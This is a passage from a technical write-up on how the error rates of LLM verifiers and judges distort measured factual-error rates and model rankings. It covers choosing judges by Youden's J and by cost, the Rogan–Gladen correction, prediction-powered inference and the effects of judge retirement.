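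Evaluators can measure human error directly by hiding claims with known answers among the items annotators label. Huang and colleagues made such claims a quarter of the items their specialists labelled. They wrote the false claims by altering sentences from real reports, and for the true ones they chose narrow statements with an explicit citation and checked each against its source. They afterwards told the specialists which claims these were, so that the specialists could confirm the answers were fair. Since four in five of the hidden claims were false, an evaluator using this method should report annotators' error rates on true and false claims separately, instead of one accuracy figure.

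### Choosing by Youden's J

Once the audit has given each candidate's two error rates, the evaluator needs a way to rank the candidates. If a model's true error rate is *e*, the verifier reports

$$m=(1-M)e+A(1-e)=A+Je$$

When a verifier has the same miss and false-alarm rates on two models' outputs, *A* cancels and the measured gap between the models is *J* times the true gap. With the rates derived above for VeriScore, *J* is 0.58, so a true difference of 10 points would be measured as about 6. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis for choosing judges by *J* or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy.

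They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. In 75% of these, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked five models best, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for ordinary F1.

One of their real examples shows what J leaves out. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one.

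| | Violations found | False alarms | Accuracy | J | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 0.61 | 19.6% |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 0.49 | 11.6% |

Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is better and that choosing by accuracy would have led to the wrong judge. But Judge B's raw rate is much closer to the true 8.3%, which matters to an evaluator who publishes that rate. Judge A's advantage in comparing models is small because its many false alarms add noise. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so they would need almost the same number of responses to detect a small difference between models. A judge with a higher J can even give a wider interval after correction.

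J is therefore a good default for comparing models, provided that the verifier's error rates are similar across them. For a raw total, the relevant measure is the bias, *A*(1 − *e*) − *Me*, which is zero when misses and false alarms cancel out. If an evaluator reports both error rates, readers can work out either J or the bias.

### Choosing by cost

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, compares judges against human labels and reports their prices. In the task closest to claim verification, the judge decides whether the evidence a model cited supports each fact in a human-written list.

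| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Macro F1 | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.4% | 0.880 | 0.940 | $2.09 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, several facts at once | 93.1% | 0.827 | 0.913 | $1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.5% | 0.775 | 0.887 | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.3% | 0.779 | 0.889 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 0.768 | 0.884 | $16.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 0.791 | 0.895 | $32.10 |

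The most accurate judge costs a fifteenth as much as GPT-5.5, so price is a poor guide to quality here. Feng and colleagues instead chose the version that judges several facts at once, which saves about 66 cents per tested model over the benchmark's 1,124 questions but lowers kappa by 0.053. The saving hardly seems worth it, unless the judge also serves as a training reward.

For a harder task with three labels, in which the judge decides whether a model marked the right region of a page, they instead chose the more expensive judge, GPT-5.5. Its kappa was 0.821, against 0.791 for Qwen3.6-Plus, at about 15 times the cost. GPT-5.5 labeled three more of the 190 items correctly.

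The comparison includes neither J nor the two error rates, and accuracy and kappa can't replace them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.5 has a higher kappa. If both judged the same items, GPT-5.5 must have used the rarer label more often. A reader can't tell which judge is stricter without knowing which label was rarer.

Human labels usually cost far more than the verifier, so the evaluator should also consider doing without a verifier if it wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers on MMLU-Pro, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, they compared how many human labels two methods needed to estimate the judged model's accuracy with equal precision. The first method labels a random sample of answers by hand, and the second uses human labels to measure the judge's error rates and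 correct its verdicts. The second needed fewer labels in only six pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

These judges had no evidence to read, so a verifier with good passages should do better. The comparison also covers only a single accuracy figure. A verifier helps more when an evaluator needs a label on every claim, or will test many models and the verifier's error rates stay stable.

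### How many claims separate two candidates?

Suppose two verifiers judge the same claims, 10% of which are truly unsupported. Among the supported claims, each wrongly rejects 5% that the other accepts. Among the unsupported ones, each misses 5% that the other catches, and the weaker verifier also misses extra claims, which creates the gap in J. The table gives the random sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with 95% confidence.

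| True gap in J | Claims in the sample | Claims on which the two verifiers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 5,000 | about 520 |
| 0.10 | about 1,600 | about 170 |
| 0.20 | about 530 | about 65 |

A random audit of 300 claims would include only about 30 unsupported ones, and the margin of error on the gap would be about ±0.14. An audit this size could rule out a bad candidate but couldn't distinguish between two good ones.

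The evaluator can use the last column to save labour. If both verifiers give a claim the same verdict, it adds equally to both error counts and can't affect the gap between them. The evaluator can therefore run both verifiers on all 5,000 claims, have people label only the 520 disagreements, and use a smaller random sample to estimate how many claims of each kind there are. At four minutes per claim and two annotators, that cuts the main labelling job from about 670 hours to 70. Annotators will find these claims harder than average, and their labels measure only the gap between the two verifiers. Measuring the chosen verifier's own error rates still requires labels on claims that both accepted and claims that both rejected.

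## How the verifier changes measured error rates and model rankings

An audit measures each candidate verifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate on the evaluation's own claims. From those two rates, an evaluator can calculate a given model's measured error rate under each candidate, and how much the choice of verifier changes it.

### From two error rates to one measured rate

Take 1,000 claims from a model with a true error rate of 10%, so that 100 are unsupported and 900 are supported. A strict verifier misses 5% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. It therefore catches 95 of the 100 errors and raises 90 false alarms. It labels 185 claims unsupported, which makes the measured error rate 18.5%. For any true error rate *e*, miss rate *M* and false-alarm rate *A*, the measured rate is

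$$m=e(1-M)+(1-e)A$$

The first term is the errors the verifier catches, and the second is the supported claims it wrongly rejects. Rearranging gives *A* + *Je*, the form used earlier to choose between verifiers.

A lenient verifier might miss 40% of unsupported claims but wrongly reject only 1% of supported ones. The table compares the two verifiers on this model and on a better model.

| Per 1,000 claims | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
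|---|---|---|
| **True error rate 10%** | | |
| Errors caught + false alarms | 95 + 90 | 60 + 9 |
| Measured error rate | 18.5% | 6.9% |
| **True error rate 2%** | | |
| Errors caught + false alarms | 19 + 98 | 12 + 10 |
| Measured error rate | 11.7% | 2.2% |

The first model's measured error rate is nearly three times as high under the strict verifier as under the lenient one, and the second model's is more than five times as high. The strict verifier distinguishes supported from unsupported claims better (its *J* is 0.85, against 0.59), but its error totals are further from the true totals.

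### Why false alarms matter more as models improve

The verifier's error as a share of the true rate is

$$\frac{m-e}{e}=\frac{A(1-e)}{e}-M$$

The second term can't exceed 100%, because the verifier can't miss more errors than the model makes. The first term grows without limit as *e* falls, because there are more supported claims for every unsupported one, and each of them could trigger a false alarm. At a true error rate of 10%, the strict verifier overstates the rate by 85%. At 2%, it overstates it by 485%, and 84% of the claims it rejects are supported.

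The same problem arises in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking a policy. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping misses within a limit. It also distrusts a sudden rise in the measured rate until it has relabelled the same posts and experts have checked the ones that affect the estimate most.

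The direction of a verifier's bias can also change with the true error rate. Misses and false alarms cancel out when that rate is *A*/(*A* + *M*), which is 2.4% for the lenient verifier and 67% for the strict one. Above that rate the verifier reports too few errors, and below it too many. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. A verifier whose totals matched human labels on an older, weaker model may therefore overstate the errors of a newer, stronger one. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported improvements may come from judging errors rather than better models.

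Verifier errors can also make real improvements look smaller. When a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 2%, an 80% reduction, its measured rate falls by only 37% under the strict verifier and 68% under the lenient one.

### When the ranking holds and when it reverses

Suppose the model with the 10% true error rate is called P, and a second model, Q, has a true rate of 6%. If each verifier has the same error rates on both models, Q comes out ahead under either one:

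| | P (true rate 10%) | Q (true rate 6%) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict verifier | 18.5% | 15.1% | 3.4 points |
| Lenient verifier | 6.9% | 4.5% | 2.4 points |

Each measured gap is *J* times the true gap of 4 points, as in the earlier comparison of verifiers. A verifier with a positive *J* and the same error rates for every model therefore shrinks the gap between models but keeps them in the right order, apart from sampling error.

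The order can change if Q writes about rarer subjects. Searches find less evidence for such claims, so the verifier may reject more of the ones that are true. If the strict verifier's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15% on Q's claims, Q's measured rate becomes

$$0.06\times 0.95+0.94\times 0.15=19.8\%$$

Q now looks worse than P, although it makes 40% fewer errors. If the miss rate is the same for both models, the ranking reverses when

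$$(A_Q-A_P)(1-e_Q)>J_P\,(e_P-e_Q)$$

where *J*<sub>P</sub> is the verifier's *J* on P's claims. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 13.7% on Q's claims would be enough. If the two models' true rates were only one point apart, an increase of less than one point would do it. Differences this small are hard to rule out with an audit of a few hundred claims.

A verifier with a high *J* can rank two models in the wrong order even when a lenient verifier ranks them correctly. Suppose the lenient verifier's false-alarm rate also rises by half on Q's claims, from 1% to 1.5%. Q's measured error rate is then 5.0%, still below P's 6.9%, because an increase of half a percentage point is too small to change the order.

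Differences in the miss rate can also reverse a ranking, for example when the verifier has learned the same falsehoods as one of the models.

In the comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B described earlier, Fiedler found that two judges reversed the models' ranking on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4 31B's put it 11.5 points behind. Both 95% confidence intervals were entirely below zero. Judging more answers would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. Using a second judge from another company didn't reveal the problem, because both judges made the same mistake.

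On mathematics, Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points, but both judges again put it significantly behind, by 4.6 and 3.8 points. This error was harder to predict from the audit than the one in biology, because neither judge's *J* differed significantly between the models. A verifier can therefore misrank two close models even when it seems to treat them alike.

These were multiple-choice questions, but FActScore's biographies contain a similar case. One of its estimators ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, although PerplexityAI scored 13 points higher under human labels. A verifier that labels claims better than chance and has the same error rates on both systems is very unlikely to reverse a gap that large, so that estimator's error rates almost certainly differed between the two.

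### Two judges and two raters on the same claims

The examples with P and Q assume that only the verifier changes. Some published comparisons come close to that and show how large the effect is in practice. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, tested a system that answers residents' questions about data centers, using retrieved documents, county statistics and public comments. GPT-4o extracted claims from the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra then each judged whether the same retrieved text supported the same claims.

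Two people also labelled each of 185 sampled claims. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of these claims as unsupported, GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%, and the human raters flagged 9.5% on average.

That 9.5% is uncertain. The raters gave the same label to 88.6% of the claims; they both rejected 7 and disagreed on another 21. Counting only the claims that both rejected gives an error rate of 3.8%, the same as GPT-4o's. Counting every claim that either rejected gives 15.1%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's. Both judges' error rates therefore fall within the range of defensible human answers.

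The totals don't show whether the judges flagged the same claims as the raters, but the published agreement rates are detailed enough to work that out. The table treats each rater's labels in turn as the truth and includes the other rater for comparison.

| Compared with a rater's labels | Claims flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other rater | 9.5% | 60% | 6% | 0.34 |
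| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 83% | 2% | 0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 57% | 10% | 0.32 |

GPT-6 Astra matched a rater about as well as the other rater did, while GPT-4o accepted most of the claims the raters rejected. Yet GPT-4o had higher raw agreement with the raters, at 90.0% compared with 85.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues consider a judge reliable if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. GPT-4o passes that test, but a judge that accepted every claim would also pass, because it would have agreed with the raters 90.5% of the time.

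The two judges differ largely because of one question of interpretation. GPT-6 Astra flagged all 7 claims that GPT-4o did, plus 18 more. Both raters had accepted 15 of those 18, and 11 of those involved the same issue of scope, repeated across test conditions. If the definition had required accepting such claims, GPT-6 Astra would have flagged 7.6% of the sample, less than the raters did.

The choice of judge also affected the comparison between versions of the system. The system can answer plainly, as an environmental advocate, as a corporate executive, or as an exchange between the two. The table shows the share of claims that each judge labelled unsupported.

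| Version | Claims | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 84 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Environmental advocate | 75 | 0% | 10.7% |
| Corporate executive | 77 | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Exchange, advocate first | 156 | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Exchange, executive first | 150 | 4.7% | 14.7% |

The plain answer and the advocate swap places in the ranking when the judge changes, as do the two kinds of exchange. Neither swap means much, because the differences amount to a few claims. The changes in the gaps between error rates are more informative. Under GPT-4o, the executive's error rate is 5.2 points higher than that of the exchange in which the advocate speaks first, but under GPT-6 Astra the two are nearly equal. A designer deciding whether an exchange produces better-supported claims would therefore reach a different conclusion with each judge. All five versions use the same underlying model,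 so the effect could be larger or smaller between unrelated models.

### A stricter label on 12,000 claims

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello provide a much larger comparison with the claims, evidence and prompt all held constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions with claims that cited YouTube videos, and three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The judges also assigned a reason to each rejection. On general-knowledge questions, which produced 4,080 of the 11,943 claims, GPT-5.2 rejected about three times as many claims as the others:

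| Judge | Claims rejected | Rejected as "overstated" | Rejected for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 11.3% | 7.4% |

Most of the gap comes from the "overstated" label, which covers claims that exaggerate how certain or how general the source is. Without it, the three rates are within two points of each other. GPT-5.2 might have given some of these claims another label if "overstated" hadn't been available, so the label's true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Still, the judges didn't apply the label equally strictly, even though they all had the same written definition. An evaluator who sees a gap like this should look at examples of the disputed label before deciding that one judge is more accurate.

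The human checks don't show which rate is closest to the truth. In a sample of 101 claims, GPT-5.2 missed only one of the 46 that the annotator considered unsupported, and false alarms were rare for all three judges. But in another sample of 102 claims, labelled mostly by a different person, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that were labelled as supported.

Each sample contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected. The disputed claims are mainly ones that Gemini accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected, and each sample probably included fewer than ten of them because of its size. A check of the difference between the judges would have sampled those claims directly.

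### When one disputed claim relabels a whole answer

Disagreements like these can matter more when an evaluation combines claim verdicts into a single label for a long answer. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) use Llama 3.1 70B to judge the claims in long answers against Wikipedia passages, and count an answer as an error if its F1@32 is below 0.5. An answer with 30 claims scores 0.52 if the judge accepts 16 of them and 0.48 if it accepts 15. A slightly stricter judge could therefore change the labels of many answers near the cut-off by rejecting one more claim in each.

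### Five judges and two dental coaches

Evaluators who can't afford expert labels may know only how many responses each judge flagged. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) show in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that these totals can settle little. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students, and had each respond to the same 200 invented scenarios. Five judges then decided whether each response contained a hallucination, such as a patient detail that the scenario never mentioned.

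All the judges received the same responses, scenarios and prompts, but three ran locally with randomness turned off and two ran through commercial chat interfaces. The judges labelled whole responses rather than separate claims, so the rates below aren't comparable with claim-level rates.

| Judge | Granite coach flagged | Qwen coach flagged | Gap, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
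| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 1.0 (−3.0 to 5.0) |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 3.5 (−4.0 to 11.0) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 3.0 (−4.5 to 10.5) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 17.5 (9.0 to 26.5) |

The measured rates range from 3.5% to 39%. An evaluator using GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge would find a clear gap between the coaches and conclude that the Granite coach hallucinates much less, but would report no clear difference with any of the other four judges.

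GPT-6.1 Sol may have caught real hallucinations that the others missed. It may also have wrongly flagged more of the Qwen coach's responses. More than half of its gap comes from responses that no other judge flagged, 29 of them from the Qwen coach and 10 from the Granite coach. Some of the Qwen coach's responses ran on into repeated or unrelated text until they hit the length limit, but leaving those out reduced the gap only to 16.1 points.

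If each judge had the same error rates on both coaches, the formula implies that its measured gap would be *J* times the true gap. A true gap of at least 17.5 points would then imply a *J* of 0.2 or less for each of the other four judges, which would make them nearly useless. Chance is a less extreme explanation, since GPT-6.1 Sol's interval starts at 9.0 points and overlaps with Claude's, which reaches 11.0. DeShong and colleagues had no expert labels, so they leave the question open and propose that experts review the flags that only one judge raised.

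All five judges ranked the coaches in the same order, but comparing rates from different judges can reverse it. Suppose one team tested the Qwen coach with Granite-4.2-30B and published a rate of 4.5%, and another tested the Granite coach with GPT-6.1 Sol and published 21.5%. A reader would think the Qwen coach hallucinated far less, even though every judge found that it hallucinated more. Published error rates are therefore comparable only if the same verifier produced them and makes mistakes at similar rates on both models' outputs.

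## Correcting and reporting the measured error rate

In the constructed example, one model had a measured error rate of 18.5% under the strict verifier and 6.9% under the lenient one, although its true rate was 10%. An evaluator who knows a verifier's false-alarm rate *A* and Youden's *J* can work back from either figure. The measured rate *m* is *A* plus *J* times the true rate, so the estimate of the true rate is

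$$\hat e=\frac{m-A}{J}$$

The corrected error rate is (18.5% − 10%) / 0.85 = 10% with the strict verifier and (6.9% − 1%) / 0.59 = 10% with the lenient one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. They tested it with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For each of six models, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 of 100 random splits of the data. But the intervals were wide, averaging 18 to 27 percentage points from end to end.

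### Why a higher J can give a wider interval

The correction is exact only if the verifier's error rates are known exactly, and an audit only estimates them. Suppose people label 200 supported and 200 unsupported claims for the audit, and the verifier then labels 1,000 other claims. The delta method approximates the variance of the corrected rate by adding up how far it moves when each estimated input is slightly off:

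$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat e)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-e)^2\frac{A(1-A)}{n_S}+e^2\frac{M(1-M)}{n_U}\right]$$

Here *M* is the miss rate, *n* is the number of claims the verifier labels, and *n*<sub>S</sub> and *n*<sub>U</sub> are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the audit. The table shows the 95% margin of error that each term would cause on its own, in percentage points. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares.

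| Source of uncertainty | Strict verifier (*J* = 0.85) | Lenient verifier (*J* = 0.59) |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1,000 claims measured | ±2.8 | ±2.7 |
| False-alarm rate estimated from 200 claims | ±4.4 | ±2.1 |
| Miss rate estimated from 200 claims | ±0.4 | ±1.2 |
| **All three** | **±5.2** | **±3.6** |

The strict verifier has the higher *J*, but its interval is wider because the audit estimates its false-alarm rate less precisely. In an audit of 200 supported claims it raises 20 false alarms on average, but the count could easily be 14 or 26 by chance. A count of 14 gives a corrected error rate of 13.1%, and 26 gives 6.7%. The lenient verifier raises about 2 false alarms, and a count of 0 or 4 would change its corrected rate only to 11.5% or 8.4%. Uncertainty about misses matters much less, because only a tenth of the claims are unsupported.

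If half the claims were unsupported, the strict verifier would be the better choice, with a margin of ±4.7 against ±7.6 for the other. At a true rate of 2%, the margins are ±5.3 for the strict verifier and ±2.8 for the other, so neither is precise enough to show that the model makes any errors.

Having the verifier label more claims reduces only the first row of the table. To reduce the second, human annotators can label more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot audit of about ten claims of each kind, then splitting the human labels according to the measured rate and the ratio of the two error rates. For the strict verifier, their rule assigns about 345 of the 400 labels to supported claims, which cuts its margin from 5.2 to 4.4 points. Keeping the even split and having the verifier label an unlimited number of claims would cut the margin about as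 much.

### Few false alarms, and many claims from each answer

The formula understates the uncertainty when the audit contains very few false alarms. The lenient verifier has a 13% chance of raising none on 200 supported claims. If it raises none, the evaluator would estimate *A* as zero. The second term of the formula would then also be zero, as if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, and the result would be 11.5% ± 2.9. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group in the audit and adjusting the measured rate in a similar way. Their method gives about 11.1% ± 3.3.

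If a verifier raises no false alarms on *n* supported claims, its false-alarm rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This limit is a serious obstacle for evaluating the newest models, which make few errors. If a model's measured error rate is 0.9%, showing that false alarms account for at most a tenth of it would take about 3,300 supported claims with no false alarms.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate, but they apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect. They also re-estimate the error rates on a current sample drawn the same way as the content being measured.

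The formula also treats the claims as independent, but claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which fall between the errors you would get by treating every item as independent and by treating each group as a single observation. Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 40 answers of 25 claims each, and the verdicts within an answer have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then equivalent to about 290 independent claims, and the margins grow from 5.2 to 6.8 points for the strict verifier and from 3.6 to 5.5 points for the lenient one.

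A simple way to allow for this is to recalculate the result many times on random resamples of whole answers. With few answers, even this may understate the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual normal-approximation intervals fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions are clustered, and proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

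### Starting from the human labels

Rogan and Gladen's method uses people's labels only to measure the verifier's errors. If the audit is a random sample of the model's own claims, it also contains a direct estimate of the true error rate. Prediction-powered inference starts from that estimate and adjusts it with the verifier's labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the version that suits this problem best:

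$$\hat e=h+\lambda\,(m-m_{\text{audit}})$$

Here *h* is the share of audited claims that people label unsupported, *m*<sub>audit</sub> is the share of the same claims that the verifier labels unsupported, and *m* is the share of the remaining claims that the verifier labels unsupported. The weight *λ* sets how much the verifier's labels affect the estimate.

Suppose people check a random sample of 400 claims and label 11% unsupported. The strict verifier labels 19.5% of the same claims unsupported, but only 18.5% of the other 1,000. The sample seems to contain slightly too many errors, so the estimate should be lower than 11%. The best weight for the one-point difference between the verifier's rates is about 0.36, and subtracting 0.36 points from 11% gives about 10.6%.

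When *λ* is 0, the method uses only the human labels, and when *λ* is 1, it is the original prediction-powered inference. PPI++ sets *λ* from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible, and Angelopoulos and colleagues find that it is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. The table compares the methods on the constructed example, with 400 random human labels and 1,000 further verdicts.

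| 95% margin of error, in points | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.4 | ±4.0 |
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 1 | ±3.8 | ±2.7 |
| PPI++ | ±2.4 | ±2.4 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the verifier. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which it would do better, assuming unlimited verdicts. If a verifier's miss and false-alarm rates are equal, both must be below about 7% when the true error rate is 10%, and below about 2% when it is 2%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

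PPI++ is only modestly better than using human labels alone. The verifier's 1,000 verdicts help about as much as 200 extra human labels would. *J* again does not identify the better verifier, since the two are nearly tied.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples, a well-tuned PPI++ gives the narrowest interval possible from two-label verdicts. They also compared the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as the audit. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. Each audit had 40 to 50 votes, which alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges' verdicts don't seem to have narrowed the intervals.

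### What each method assumes

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates in the audit as in the evaluation. The share of unsupported claims can differ between the two, so an evaluator can audit equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, or reuse an old audit. PPI++ instead assumes that the audited claims are a random sample of the claims under evaluation, so it doesn't need the verifier's error rates to stay the same on other data.

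Suppose an evaluator reuses the audit from the 10% model on a new model whose true error rate is 5%. If the strict verifier's own error rates haven't changed, the verifier measures 14.25%. The Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives 5%. PPI++ gives about 8.5%, because it starts from the old model's 10% and moves only part of the way to 5%.

An audit that deliberately includes more rejected claims would also bias PPI++, unless the evaluator weights each label to account for how likely its claim was to be chosen. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists another requirement, that the predicting model be independent of the data used for the estimate. An evaluator who tuned the verifier's prompt on the audited claims therefore needs to audit new claims.

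### Borrowed error rates

Labelling a new audit for every model is expensive, so a team may want to measure the verifier's error rates on one model and apply them to the next. Fiedler tested this in the MMLU-Pro comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A third of the questions served as the audit, and the correction applied to both models used only Qwen 2.5's answers. This simulates the situation of a team that has labels for its current model but none for a possible replacement.

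The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

| Subject and judge | *J* on Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen 2.5's rates | Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
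| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

With error rates borrowed from another model, all four comparisons rank the wrong model higher with high confidence, and each is further from the truth than the comparison based on raw verdicts. In biology, Mistral Large wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. Correcting Gemma 3's results with Qwen 2.5's rates therefore counts the extra rejections as real errors, then enlarges them by dividing by a *J* of 0.38. This correction put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

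A shared correction can't repair a reversed ranking. It subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both models and divides by the same *J*, so the corrected gap is always the raw gap divided by *J*. That enlarges the gap and leaves the order as it was. If *A*′, *M*′ and *J*′ are the borrowed values, the correction adds this error to a model's estimated error rate:

$$\frac{(1-e)(A-A')-e(M-M')}{J'}$$

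In the earlier example with models P and Q, the strict verifier's false-alarm rate was 10% on P's claims and 15% on Q's. Correcting Q with P's rates gives an error rate of 11.5% instead of 6%, so Q still looks worse than P.

Fiedler recommends checking *J* for each model, and the difference in *J* between them, before sharing a correction. That check would have warned an evaluator in biology but not in maths, where the borrowed correction still failed. It also requires human labels for both models, so sharing a correction saves much less labelling.

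Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence, but in biology the intervals became too wide to be useful. With the same number of human labels as the borrowed correction, PPI++ got the direction of the biology gap right but overstated its size. PPI++ relies heavily on the human labels when a judge is poor, and Gemma 3 probably did unusually well on the audited third of the questions. Both judges used that same third, which would explain why PPI++ overstated the gap with both.

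Raw verdicts can also get the gap between two models right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, but they overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points.

### When the measured rate is zero

If the verifier labels nothing unsupported, *m* is zero and the corrected rate is −*A*/*J*, which is zero or negative however many errors the verifier misses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a real case in which an automatic check on a food-ordering assistant found no failures in 100 conversations, while human review found 23 distinct defects.

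Flagging no errors is even less informative when the sample is small. If a verifier catches 20% of errors and raises no false alarms, it would flag nothing in about one in 20 samples of 100 claims, even with a true error rate of 15%.

The language model in Zhang and colleagues' system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes counted as a failure. The pass-or-fail check used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not the model's quality scores. *J* was therefore close to zero for the defects people cared about, regardless of what the model could detect.

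A pipeline for checking claims could fail in the same way if its code discarded or overwrote "unsupported" verdicts. Running a few claims known to be false through the whole pipeline would reveal this. PPI++ still gives a valid estimate when every verdict is "supported", because *m* and *m*<sub>audit</sub> are both zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels.

### When the verifier is retired

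Comparing scores over time requires using the same verifier, but providers eventually retire hosted models. OpenAI marks a model as deprecated when it announces the model's retirement, and the model stops accepting requests after its shutdown date. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, with GPT-5.5 as the replacement. FACTS Grounding uses GPT-5 as a judge, so its later scores may have to come from a different model.

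If a team replaced the strict verifier with the lenient one between two annual reports, an unchanged model's measured error rate would fall from 18.5% to 6.9%.

The team also cannot assume that a newer version is stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several judges score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was clearly stricter than GPT-5.4, and in 33% of cases the two put a proposal on opposite sides of the cut-off. Rescaling the scores with a set of 48 proposals reduced this to 19%. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which rescaling cannot fix.

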